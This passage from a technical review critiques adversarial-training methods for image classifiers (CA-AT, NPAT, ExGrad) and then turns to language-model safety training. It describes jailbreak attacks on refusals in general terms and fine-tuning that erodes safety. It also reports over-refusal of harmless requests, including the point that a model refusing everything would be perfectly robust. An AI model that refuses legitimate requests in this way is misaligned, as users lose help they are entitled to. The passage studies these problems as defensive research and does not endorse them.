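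That could still be a fair trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but it looks worse next to a result in *Generalist++*. A ResNet-18 trained there with the equal-weight sum reached 87.3% clean and 40.1% AutoAttack accuracy, better than CA-AT on both. The training schedules differ, but CA-AT is supposed to improve on this method.

The l2 results are the best evidence in CA-AT's favour. Under a targeted AutoPGD attack with a budget of 0.5, CA-AT kept 53.6% accuracy and the equal-weight sum 53.3%, and the two stayed within about 1.5 points up to a budget of 2. Equal robustness with 4.2 points more clean accuracy would be a real gain. But under plain l2 PGD, CA-AT's accuracy was 82.1% at a budget of 0.5 and still 81.9% at 2, so attacks were clearly ineffective here too, and the full AutoAttack might show a difference in robustness between the networks.

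Xue and colleagues report gains in other settings. They fine-tuned two transformers adversarially trained on ImageNet, adding small trainable modules and keeping most weights fixed. On photographs of birds and dogs, CA-AT gave the shifted-window transformer (Swin) a better trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy than the weighted sum did. The advantage was smaller for a standard vision transformer and for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. They also tried a larger perturbation budget in training, where a method that resolves gradient conflict ought to help most. At the larger budget, the weighted sum lost both clean and adversarial accuracy, while CA-AT improved. The tests used one-step attacks and PGD, so the doubts about PGD apply here too. The description of the larger-budget experiment is also inconsistent, with a ResNet-34 and a budget of 16/255 in the text but a ResNet-18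 and 12/255 in the caption.

### Changes that leave clean predictions alone

Null-space projection tries to avoid the conflict by restricting which changes adversarial training may make. Hu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *NPAT*, apply it to the last layer of a network. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features h, and the last layer computes the logits $W^\top h + b$. If an attack changes the features by Δh, the logits change by $W^\top \Delta h$. The null space is the set of changes for which this is zero, and the matrix

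$$P = I - W(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top$$

projects any vector onto it.

Suppose there are two features and a single score, 3h₁ + 4h₂. Projecting the vector (5, 0) removes its part along (3, 4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4). Adding this to the features changes the score by 3 × 3.2 − 4 × 2.4 = 0. With 512 features and ten classes, the null space normally has 502 dimensions, so the features can change in 502 independent directions without affecting the logits.

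Hu and colleagues first train a network naturally and compute P from its last layer. They then use P in two separate algorithms.

- Null-space projected data augmentation (NPDA) changes the attack. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, projects it with P, carries the result back to the image, and takes PGD steps in that direction. The whole network then trains on these images.
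- Null-space projected gradient descent (NPGD) changes the training step. It uses ordinary attacked images and updates the earlier layers as usual, but multiplies the gradient of the last layer by P.

NPDA looks for images that the natural network would still classify as before, but the projected gradient its attack follows is zero at first, apart from rounding errors. The last layer starts out as the natural one, so the gradient with respect to the features is W times the gradient with respect to the logits, and PW = 0. The projected gradient becomes useful only as the last layer moves away from its starting weights, so NPDA probably trains on much weaker attacks than PGD does.

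There is also a gap in NPGD's guarantee that the adversarially trained network's outputs on clean images stay close to the natural network's. If the last layer changes by ΔW, the logits of a clean image change by $\Delta W^\top h$. This is zero only if the columns of ΔW are at right angles to the clean features, whereas P puts them at right angles to the old weights. P's condition is enough if the clean features are combinations of the ten weight vectors, which may be roughly true after long natural training but isn't guaranteed. Hu and colleagues' proof also treats the features as fixed, although NPGD trains all the earlier layers without restriction, and these hold more than 99.9% of the weights in a network the size of a ResNet-18.

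Hu and colleagues started every method from the same naturally trained network, a residual network pre-trained on ImageNet. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results as accuracies, converted from error rates.

| Method | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 94.3 | 15.7 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 87.6 | 76.4 | 76.3 |
| TRADES | 88.0 | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| TRADES, β = 0.01 | 93.1 | 37.9 | 36.3 |
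| TRADES with NPDA | 93.6 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| TRADES with NPGD | 93.5 | 71.8 | 71.6 |

NPGD adds 5.5 points of clean accuracy to TRADES and loses 1.7 points of robustness. Weakening TRADES to β = 0.01 (see that row) raises its clean accuracy to about the same level but halves its robustness. In a sweep of β for NPGD, this time with PGD as the training attack, β = 5 gave 92.2% clean and 76.0% AutoAttack accuracy. That is nearly as robust as adversarial training, with clean accuracy 4.5 points higher. Unlike CA-AT networks, these networks have almost the same accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack.

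The attacks were probably much smaller than their stated budget of 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training appears to reach 76.3%, more than the 73.7% of the leading network in the human study of CIFAR-10, and even the natural network still reaches 15.8%. Hu and colleagues normalised the images by subtracting the mean colour and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about a quarter of the full colour range on CIFAR-10. If they applied the budget after this step, 8/255 corresponds to about 2/255 in the original image. The comparisons between methods would still be fair, but on a much easier problem, and NPGD's advantage might disappear at the usual budget.

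On SVHN, NPGD's robust accuracy under AutoAttack is most likely 36.9%, about half of adversarial training's 72.7%, while its clean accuracy is 2.2 points higher. The main results table lists NPGD's error as 36.87%, but the sweep of β lists it as 63.13% for the same setting. The two numbers add up to 100, which suggests that the table gives accuracy instead of error. Hu and colleagues also describe a gap of 35.83 points between NPGD and adversarial training, whose error is 27.30%, and this matches the sweep.

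How much robustness such restricted updates can add depends partly on how far the attack moves the features. If a stricter method kept ΔW at right angles to the clean features, the logits for an attacked image with features h + Δh would change by $\Delta W^\top \Delta h$, so the update could act only on the difference between attacked and clean features. To raise one logit by 1, the change in that class's weights would need a length of at least 0.2 if Δh has length 5, and at least 2 if Δh has length 0.5. The larger change is more likely to disturb predictions on clean images that weren't in the training set.

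Attacks move the features of a naturally trained network a long way, but they move those of a robust network less, which leaves less to correct. In the pairing method with the most similar features, the cosine between clean and attacked features was 0.9985, so only about 5.5% of an attacked feature vector's length was at right angles to its clean counterpart. The part outside the span of all clean features is even smaller. With 50,000 training images and 512 features, that span would normally fill the whole space, so restricting updates to the exact null space would rule out any update. A practical method has to ignore directions in which clean features vary only slightly, which makes its guarantee approximate.

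Most of NPGD's robustness must therefore come from the earlier layers, which it trains in the ordinary way. The projection removes only ten of the 512 directions available to each class's weights. It could still have a large effect if the clean and attacked features lie mostly in those ten directions, because the last layer would then barely move from its naturally trained weights. Hu and colleagues tried to enlarge the null space by inserting a wider layer before the logits, but this lowered NPGD's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.0% with 512 features to 69.8% with 1,024, 48.8% with 2,048 and 61.9% with 4,096. A simpler control would be to freeze the naturally trained last layer and give the rest of the network ordinary adversarial training. If that matched NPGD's accuracy, the gain would come from keeping that layer, and the projection would be unnecessary.

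## Is it ever better to subtract the clean gradient?

When natural and adversarial training conflict, AT-GP drops the natural update and CA-AT adds more of the clean gradient. ExGrad can also subtract the clean gradient by giving it a negative coefficient. For each batch, Ye and colleagues set ExGrad's coefficients by measuring how several candidate gradients change the network's predictions on attacked images. The clean gradient's coefficient soon turns negative in almost every batch.

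This contradicts the case for bringing natural training into adversarial training much less than it seems to, given what a negative coefficient means and which attacks the resulting gains hold up against.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

One of ExGrad's candidate gradients comes from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a method against overfitting. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 that correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. They noticed that this gap tends to be smaller when the network's weights lie in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely raise the adversarial loss. AWP steers training towards such regions by attacking the weights as well as the images:

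1. Attack the batch with PGD.
2. Change the weights slightly in the direction that most raises the loss on the attacked images. In each layer, the length of the change is at most a small fraction γ of the length of the layer's weights.
3. Compute the gradient at the changed weights.
4. Restore the original weights and apply the gradient to them.

This adds about 8% to the training time. On CIFAR-10, it raised the ResNet-18's best accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 52.8% to 55.4% and its accuracy at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7%. Random changes to the weights had almost no effect unless they were far larger, and then they made the network harder to train.

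### How ExGrad chooses the coefficients

ExGrad computes the clean gradient, the adversarial gradient and the AWP gradient for each batch. It compares them by their effect on the adversarial margin, which is the correct class's logit on an attacked image minus the highest other logit. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the margin is 1. A negative margin means the attack succeeded.

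1. Take a trial step against one gradient, using a tenth of the learning rate.
2. Record how the margin of each attacked image changes, then restore the weights. Do the same for the other two gradients.
3. Use these measurements to predict the margins for any mixture of the three gradients, and find the best mixture.
4. Take one real training step with that mixture.

Let $r_j$ be the predicted margin of image $j$, divided by the standard deviation of its logits, and let $m$ be the number of images in the batch. Step 3 solves

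$$\max_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log\frac{1}{1+e^{-r_j(\beta)}} \quad \text{with} \quad \beta_c+\beta_a+\beta_w=1, \quad \beta_c^2+\beta_a^2+\beta_w^2\le R^2$$

where $\beta_c$, $\beta_a$ and $\beta_w$ are the coefficients of the clean, adversarial and AWP gradients. The logarithm makes vulnerable images count most: a small improvement to a scaled margin of −2 is worth about seven times as much as the same improvement to a margin of +2.

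The constraints fix the sum of the coefficients and limit their size, but they don't require each one to be positive. At the smallest possible radius, R = 0.58, all three coefficients must equal ⅓. Negative coefficients become possible once R exceeds 0.71. The lowest allowed clean coefficient is −0.12 at R = 0.8, −0.33 at R = 1.0 and −0.53 at R = 1.2.

Because the coefficients have a fixed sum, lowering the clean gradient's coefficient raises the total for the other two. Suppose a trial step raises the average margin by 1 unit with the clean gradient and by 4 units with each of the others. The predicted rise is then 4 units for an even mixture of the adversarial and AWP gradients, but −⅓ + 8/3 + 8/3 = 5 units for coefficients of −⅓, ⅔ and ⅔. The best clean coefficient is negative because the clean gradient helps less than the other two, even though it would make the network more robust on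 its own.

### Negative coefficient, positive direction

Ye and colleagues trained a WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10. At a radius of R = 0.8, the clean coefficient was negative in 58% of batches in the first epoch and soon afterward in nearly all batches. It became more negative at larger radii. At R = 1.0, the average coefficients at the checkpoints they tested were −0.326 (clean), 0.601 (adversarial) and 0.725 (AWP).

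That clean coefficient is almost at its lower limit of −0.333. Ye and colleagues say they measured the subtraction and did not prescribe it. This is true of its sign, but R largely determines its size.

A negative coefficient also doesn't mean that the update works against clean images, because the adversarial and AWP gradients usually point partly in the clean direction themselves. Take a clean gradient of (3, 4), an adversarial gradient of (5, 0) and an AWP gradient of (5, −1), with coefficients of −0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. The combined gradient is

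$$-0.2\,(3,4) + 0.6\,(5,0) + 0.6\,(5,-1) = (5.4,\,-1.4)$$

Its inner product with the clean gradient is 16.2 − 5.6 = 10.6, so a small step of size η still lowers the clean loss by about 10.6η. The subtracted part contributes −5 to this total, and the other two gradients contribute 15.6. The step would raise the clean loss only if those two contributed less than 5.

Ye and colleagues measured the net effect by dividing this inner product by the squared length of the clean gradient, which gives 10.6/25 = 0.42 in the example. This ratio is the update's first-order progress on the clean loss relative to that of a natural training step at the same learning rate. Over the last 50 epochs of one run at each radius, the net effect averaged 0.73 at R = 0.8, 0.27 at R = 1.0 and 0.15 at R = 1.2. It was negative in no batches at R = 0.8, 0.9% of them at R = 1.0 and 22% at R = 1.2. So even with the strongest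 subtraction, most updates still improved the clean loss, though slowly.

Ordinary training has a precedent for this. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes gradients at perturbed weights, much as AWP does, but on clean images. Yue, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Revisited*, combined the perturbed gradient $g'$ with the unperturbed gradient $g$, again using coefficients that sum to one. In one of their best settings on CIFAR-10, the coefficients were about 7.3 and −6.3. This mixture can also be written as

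$$7.3\,g' - 6.3\,g = g + 7.3\,(g' - g)$$

Yue and colleagues' method follows the unperturbed gradient $g$ and amplifies the difference that the perturbation makes, which leaves $g$ with a negative coefficient. With a WRN-28-10, the test error fell from 2.94% with SAM to 2.74%. A ResNet-18 also reached a lower unperturbed loss than with SAM, 0.009 against 0.034, despite the negative coefficient on that loss. But in the main version of the method, momentum accumulates $g$ about tenfold and does not accumulate the difference, so over many steps the total coefficient of $g$ is positive.

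### Subtracting compared with leaving out

To test whether subtracting the clean gradient helps more than ignoring it, Ye and colleagues fixed the clean coefficient and used ExGrad to set the other two. The table shows the results for the WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10 at R = 1.0.

| Clean coefficient | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.9 | 55.5 |
| 0 | 83.3 | 56.4 |
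| −0.1 | 81.8 | 57.1 |
| −0.2 | 81.2 | 57.4 |
| Chosen for each batch | 81.2 | 59.0 |

As the clean coefficient falls from 0.1 to −0.2, each point gained in PGD accuracy comes with a loss of two points in clean accuracy. Subtracting the clean gradient continues the same tradeoff as reducing its coefficient towards zero, much like raising β in TRADES. The sweep also raises the total coefficient of the two adversarial gradients from 0.9 to 1.2, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the clean direction.

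Choosing the coefficients for each batch gives 1.6 points more PGD accuracy than a fixed −0.2, at the same clean accuracy. Some of that gain comes from a more negative average coefficient. When Ye and colleagues fixed all three coefficients at the averages given above, PGD accuracy was 58.4%, so the measurements on each batch seem to add about 0.6 points.

A larger radius also lengthens the update, which could act like a higher learning rate. At R = 1.2, the update was 22% longer than the AWP gradient. Ye and colleagues therefore rescaled every update to the length of the AWP gradient. This changed PGD accuracy by only +0.1, −0.3 and −0.4 points at the three radii, and clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the direction of the update must explain most of the effect.

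Ye and colleagues also removed one gradient at a time, but this control gives little support to their conclusion that subtraction needs both the adversarial and the AWP gradient. With only two gradients, R = 1.0 rules out subtraction, because two coefficients that sum to one and whose squares sum to at most one must both lie between 0 and 1. The clean and adversarial gradients together gave 53.4% PGD accuracy, the same as ordinary adversarial training. The clean and AWP gradients gave 56.4%, about the same as AWP alone. These results are what one would expect if ExGrad set the clean coefficient close to zero, the lowest value allowed. Subtracting the clean gradient from the ordinary adversarial gradient, without AWP, remains untested.

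### Results under AutoAttack

The main experiments include AutoAttack, unlike the sweep and these controls. Each table cell gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over three runs. ImageNet-100 consists of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with an attack budget of 4/255 instead of 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-4 (%) | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 (%) | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-4 (%) | ImageNet-100, WRN-28-4 (%) |
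|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.0 / 49.1 | 85.7 / 51.8 | 53.7 / 24.4 | 75.9 / 44.8 |
| AWP | 82.6 / 51.1 | 86.1 / 53.5 | 54.0 / 25.8 | 73.0 / 43.2 |
| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.8 / 51.3 | 85.3 / 54.0 | 57.8 / 27.5 | 73.5 / 45.4 |
| ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 81.2 / 50.7 | 84.6 / 52.7 | 54.3 / 27.6 | 71.2 / 45.6 |
| ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.8 / 50.0 | 83.3 / 51.0 | 50.7 / 26.8 | 69.1 / 44.6 |

On CIFAR-10, stronger subtraction isn't worthwhile. ExGrad at R = 1.0, the setting used in the sweep, has lower clean and AutoAttack accuracy than AWP on both networks, although its PGD accuracy is 2.5 points higher on the smaller network and 3.3 points higher on the larger one.

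On the smaller network, AWP's accuracy is 5.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. For ExGrad, the gap is 5.3 points at R = 0.8, 8.2 at R = 1.0 and 9.3 at R = 1.2. Nearly all of AutoAttack's additional successes come from its targeted attack. Switching from AWP to ExGrad at R = 1.0 raises accuracy under the cross-entropy version of AutoPGD from 55.8% to 57.6%, but lowers it under the targeted version from 51.1% to 50.7%. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements depend on the attack. ExGrad improves the margins of images produced by a cross-entropy attack, which helps most against attacks of the same kind.

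GAIRAT, an earlier method, had a similar problem. It gives more weight to images that PGD can push over the decision boundary in few steps, much as ExGrad's score favours images with small margins. GAIRAT's reported accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 was 53.8%, against 46.7% for Mądry and colleagues' network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits by ten inside the attack, and GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.9%. Using 200 attack steps instead barely lowered it. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes another way in which gradient attacks can overstate robustness without the usual signs of gradient masking, and reports it in 6 of 17 defences based on adversarial training. ExGrad's weakness is much milder than GAIRAT's, but its PGD gains at large radii deserve little weight.

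At R = 0.8 the results are better. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, ExGrad has 1.1 points more clean accuracy than AWP. Its 0.2-point advantage under AutoAttack is smaller than the spread between runs. With the larger network, ExGrad gains 0.5 points over AWP under AutoAttack and loses 0.8 on clean images. On ImageNet-100 it beats AWP on both measures, but AWP does worse there than ordinary adversarial training. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, ExGrad gains 0.6 points of robust accuracy and loses 2.3 points of clean accuracy.

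CIFAR-100 is the strongest case. ExGrad gains 3.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.8 points under AutoAttack, both well beyond the spread between runs.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from subtraction. An even mixture of the adversarial and AWP gradients is, to a first approximation, the AWP gradient for a weight perturbation half as large. Ye and colleagues used γ = 0.01 for AWP. Wu and colleagues also used 0.01 in some experiments but chose 0.005 for their wide networks on CIFAR-10. ExGrad might therefore help partly because it corrects a perturbation that was too strong.

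The CIFAR-10 sweep offers some support for this. With a clean coefficient of zero, clean accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 82.6% for AWP and 83.8% for ExGrad at R = 0.8, and all three had about 56.5% accuracy under PGD. So more than half of the gain in clean accuracy appeared without any subtraction. The same test on CIFAR-100, or AWP with a smaller γ, would show whether the larger gain on CIFAR-100 has the same source.

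The choice of checkpoints adds some uncertainty. For each run, Ye and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, object that this leaks information from the test set, and recommend using images held out from training to choose the checkpoint. In their experiment, the checkpoint chosen this way had a robust error of 46.9%, and the best checkpoint on the test set had 46.7%. That difference of 0.2 percentage points is about as large as ExGrad's AutoAttack gain on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network. Ye and colleagues applied the same rule to every method, so most of the benefit should cancel out. But the rule could understate AutoAttack accuracy at large radii, where the best checkpoint under PGD may not be the best under AutoAttack.

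ExGrad takes 76 seconds per epoch on an H100 GPU, 1.45 times as long as AWP and 1.72 times as long as ordinary adversarial training. It does not slow down the trained network.

### Does this contradict adding natural training?

ExGrad's score contains no term for clean images, so a negative coefficient can't show that the clean gradient is bad for clean accuracy. In the sweep, the clean gradient improved clean accuracy. With a clean coefficient of 0.1, the network had 84.9% clean accuracy, 2.3 points more than with AWP, and its accuracy under PGD was about 1 point lower.

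The conflict with Jiang and Singh is more direct, because they argue that natural training also improves robustness. Their argument is about sampling noise, and they expect the natural direction to make the update more accurate for images outside the training set. ExGrad measures margins on the same attacked images that produced the adversarial gradient. A step against that gradient does well on those images partly because it fits their accidental features, so the comparison favours the adversarial gradient and would miss any benefit that appears only on new images.

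Results from other methods don't support subtraction as a general rule. Wu and colleagues added AWP to TRADES, whose loss includes the clean loss with a positive weight. Their WRN-34-10 reached 85.4% clean and 56.2% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. ExGrad at R = 0.8 matches that clean accuracy on the same architecture, but its robust accuracy is 2.2 points lower. Wu and colleagues picked the best checkpoint separately for each attack, which raises their figures slightly. Still, AWP without TRADES reached 54.0% in their experiments and 53.5% in Ye and colleagues', so the two set-ups seem close enough to compare.

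The effect of adding clean images can also depend on the network. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes training on a mixture of clean images and several attack budgets. On CIFAR-10, a larger share of clean images raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% and its accuracy at 8/255 from 43.5% to 44.9%. For a WRN-28-10, it raised clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.6% but lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 48.3% to 46.6%.

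A small change to ExGrad, computing the three gradients on one batch and measuring the margins on another, would test Jiang and Singh's argument directly. If natural training helps robustness by reducing noise, the clean coefficient should then be less negative, especially with small batches, whose gradients are noisiest.

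## Does mixing in ordinary training help language models?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but people can often get around a refusal by rewording the request or adding text to it. A robust language model keeps refusing despite these attacks. Researchers measure robustness with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The counterpart of clean accuracy is usefulness on ordinary requests, including harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

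Models refuse some of these questions even without adversarial training. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that a standard Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights refused 5.2% of the harmless requests in the XSTest benchmark and 67.2% of those in OR-Bench.

### Why the ordinary data has to stay

In image classification, a clean image and its attacked copy have the same correct label, and the worst-case loss already covers both. For a language model, harmful and harmless requests are different inputs with different correct answers. A low loss on attacked harmful requests therefore guarantees nothing about harmless ones, and a model that refuses everything would be perfectly robust. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes label invariance, where the prediction must stay the same under small changes to the input,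 from output safety, where the model must avoid harmful text whatever the prompt.

The same difference means that a model can, in principle, be made safer without becoming less useful. If it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, it can refuse only the harmful ones. A conflict like the one Tsipras and colleagues constructed arises only if an attack can make a harmful request look the same to the model as a harmless one.

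The training procedure carries over from images more directly. A language model first turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) runs PGD on these numbers, which is much faster than searching for actual prompts that break the model. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a combined loss that, for one harmful and one ordinary example, amounts to

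$$\alpha\left[\log p(h \mid x+\delta) - \log p(s \mid x+\delta)\right] - \log p(v \mid u)$$

Here $x$ is the embedded harmful request, δ is the attack's change to it, $h$ is a harmful answer and $s$ is a safe one. The bracketed part makes the harmful answer less likely and the safe one more likely. The last term is ordinary training on a request $u$ with a good answer $v$.

*MixAT* (2025) uses the same three terms but starts about half of its attacks from a reworded version of the harmful request. Hu and colleagues' method, DAT, trains on more varied harmful prompts, which a second language model generates, and replaces the last term with

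$$\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_0(\cdot \mid u)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid u)\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the model before adversarial training. This resembles logit pairing, except that it pairs two versions of the model on one prompt instead of two inputs to one model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also keeps the model close to its original on harmless prompts, explicitly to stop it from refusing everything.

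### Knowledge survives, willingness to answer doesn't

The table shows how often at least one of several attacks succeeds, how many of XSTest's harmless requests the model answers, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Training for all the adversarially trained models included a loss on ordinary data. The two papers score XSTest differently, so only rows from the same paper are comparable.

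| Paper and model | Training | Some attack succeeds (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MixAT*, Llama 3 8B | none | 90.0 | 98.0 | 60.8 |
| | CAT | 82.5 | 48.4 | 58.0 |
| | MixAT | 25.0 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| *MixAT*, Zephyr 7B | none | 100.0 | 98.8 | 56.2 |
| | CAT | 67.5 | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| | MixAT | 15.0 | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Hu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | none | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
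| | CAT | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| | DAT | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |
| Hu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B | none | 100 | 74.8 | 78.9 |
| | CAT | 93 | 54.4 | 78.7 |
| | DAT | 18 | 46.4 | 77.3 |

In the first comparison, CAT halves the share of harmless requests that Llama 3 answers but lowers its MMLU accuracy by less than 3 points. Checking only MMLU would miss most of the damage. Hu and colleagues take their ordinary data from UltraChat, a large set of chat conversations that probably contains few harmless requests that sound harmful. If so, the loss on ordinary data does little to keep the model from refusing such requests.

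Two of the comparisons show a clear improvement in the trade-off. On Zephyr, MixAT is more robust than CAT and answers harmless requests more often. On Llama 3, DAT answers them as often as CAT does and cuts the attack success rate from 88% to 36%. But CAT also trains on ordinary data, so the gains must come mostly from the more varied harmful prompts in MixAT and DAT.

As with PGD and AutoAttack, testing against a single attack can make a defence look much better than it is. In Hu and colleagues' tests of CAT on Llama 3, two standard attacks succeeded 4% and 13% of the time, while the most effective attack succeeded 88% of the time. The samples are also small. These tests used 100 harmful requests, and *MixAT* used 40, so each request in *MixAT* changes the result by 2.5 percentage points.

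### Reweighting and removing the ordinary data

Fu and Wang measure usefulness by how often a judge model prefers a model's answer to an older model's, with a correction for length. CAT lowered this rate for all six models they trained, from 91.1% to 77.1% for Qwen2.5 and from 91.0% to 15.8% for Mistral. Fu and Wang then reduced the adversarial weight α from 0.5 to 0.1 and added a penalty that evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix.

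With ordinary data given relatively more weight, usefulness rose from 36.7% to 65.1% for Vicuna and from 15.8% to 29.1% for Mistral, but fell from 45.7% to 29.7% for Llama 3.1 and by 1 to 3 points for the other three models. Robustness didn't consistently fall. One standard attack succeeded more often against Vicuna (16.4%, up from 12.6%) but less often against Llama 2 (15.6%, down from 23.6%). Because both changes were made together, these results don't show the effect of reweighting alone.

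Hu and colleagues varied λ and the number of attack steps together, so their results also can't separate the effects of the two. Models that were more willing to answer were less robust, though DAT kept a better trade-off than CAT throughout.

The clearest test of leaving out ordinary data used safety training without attacks. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10,000 safety examples, with and without 10,000 ordinary ones. The table gives results for direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Higher scores are better on both StrongReject, which tests responses to harmful requests, and IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

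| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: StrongReject | Llama 3.1 8B: IFEval | Qwen2.5 7B: StrongReject | Qwen2.5 7B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 | 44.8 | 64.3 |
| Safety data only | 97.7 | 41.2 | 63.6 | 63.2 |
| Safety and ordinary data | 57.3 | 64.5 | 46.9 | 62.9 |
| Safety data with projection | 85.9 | 63.8 | 72.6 | 63.4 |

On Llama, mixing in ordinary data restores most of the lost ability to follow instructions but removes almost all of the safety gain. Qwen had lost little of that ability, and mixing still removes most of its safety gain. Sun and colleagues tried only equal amounts of the two kinds of data, so a smaller share of ordinary examples might work better.

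### Projecting the safety gradient

The last row of the table is Sun and colleagues' own method. It projects the safety gradient so that, to first order, a training step leaves the loss on ordinary tasks unchanged:

1. Compute one gradient on a small set of examples of helpful answers and another on a set about truthfulness. About 200 examples of each are enough.
2. Remove from the safety gradient everything that lies in the plane of these two gradients.
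3. Take the training step with what remains.
4. Recompute the two reference gradients every few steps.

With a single reference gradient, step 2 uses the same formula as gradient surgery but applies it even when the gradients agree. Suppose the safety gradient is (5, 0) and the ordinary gradient is (3, 4). Projection removes (1.8, 2.4), the safety gradient's component along the ordinary gradient, and keeps (3.2, −2.4). With an adversarial gradient of (5, 0), the theorem behind AT-GP instead keeps (1.8, 2.4) in full and shrinks (3.2, −2.4).

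AT-GP is meant to improve the adversarial update, whereas Sun and colleagues start from a model that already has its ordinary skills and try to preserve them. Their projection loses a benefit when the gradients agree, because the unprojected step in the example would have lowered the ordinary loss too.

On Llama, projection keeps about 70% of the safety gain and preserves instruction following almost as well as mixing in ordinary data. On Qwen, it improves safety more than training on safety data alone. It also takes less time than mixing. Sun and colleagues' supervised training took 1 hour 49 minutes with safety data alone, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and 4 hours 5 minutes with ordinary data added.

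Their controls suggest that the direction of the projection matters. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, safety training lowered Qwen's score from 3.3% to 1.6%. The score was 3.4% with projection against both reference gradients, but only 1.9% with projection against the helpfulness gradient alone. When the reference gradients were never recomputed, the score was 1.5%, so outdated directions gave no protection on this test. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) also projects the safety gradient away from general abilities, but in reinforcement learning.

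### Projecting the usefulness gradient

Other researchers put safety ahead of usefulness. When a company lets customers fine-tune a safe model on their own data, the fine-tuning can undo the model's safety training. To prevent this, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply gradient surgery only to the customer's gradient, then add the unaltered safety gradient. The safety gradient comes from a loss that keeps the model's answers to harmful requests close to the original model's.

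Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model to classify the sentiment of sentences, using 1,000 customer examples of which 5% to 25% were harmful. On average, the model then gave unsafe answers to 49.4% of harmful requests. Mixing in 100 safety examples reduced this to 22.8%, and their projection method reduced it to 4.0%. Accuracy on the sentiment task was 94.3% without any defence, 94.2% with mixing and 93.7% with projection.

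It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from projection. The safety gradient also has the same weight as the customer's in every step, whereas mixing makes only one example in eleven a safety example. The measured conflict between the gradients is slight, with a cosine of −0.05 at 25% harmful data. If both gradients have length 1, their plain sum makes 0.95 units of progress on safety, and projection raises this to 1. Projection matters much more if the customer's gradient is far longer. If it were twenty times as long as the safety gradient, the plain sum would make no progress on safety. This could happen early in training, because the safety loss and its gradient are zero while the model is still identical to the original. Training with an equal-weight sum and the same safety loss, but no projection, would show how much projection contributes.

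With no harmful data, the cosine between the two gradients was 0.02. If whole updates were as weakly aligned as these gradients, AT-GP would scale the ordinary update down to 2% of its length. Image classifiers learn to recognise the same objects in clean and attacked images, so their two gradients are more likely to align.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, did find that the safety and usefulness gradients often conflict on harmless mathematics and programming data. They compute the safety gradient from a single example, find its roughly ten strongest directions in each block of weights, and remove these from the usefulness gradient when the two gradients conflict. They never add the safety gradient to the update.

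Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on programming raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 28.5%. Mixing in safety examples reduced the rate to 20.0%, and projection reduced it to 0.0%, while the programming score fell only from 98.3% to 98.0%. In fine-tuning on mathematics, projection lowered the attack success rate from 7.6% to 0.0% and accuracy from 84.9% to 84.7%.

Projection sometimes left a model safer than it was before fine-tuning. The attack success rate against Mistral fell from 23.6% before fine-tuning to 1.8% after projected training on mathematics. A one-sided rule could have this effect because it blocks steps that harm safety but allows those that happen to improve it. The model may also have started refusing more requests of every kind, which the usefulness measures here, task accuracy and MMLU, wouldn't detect.

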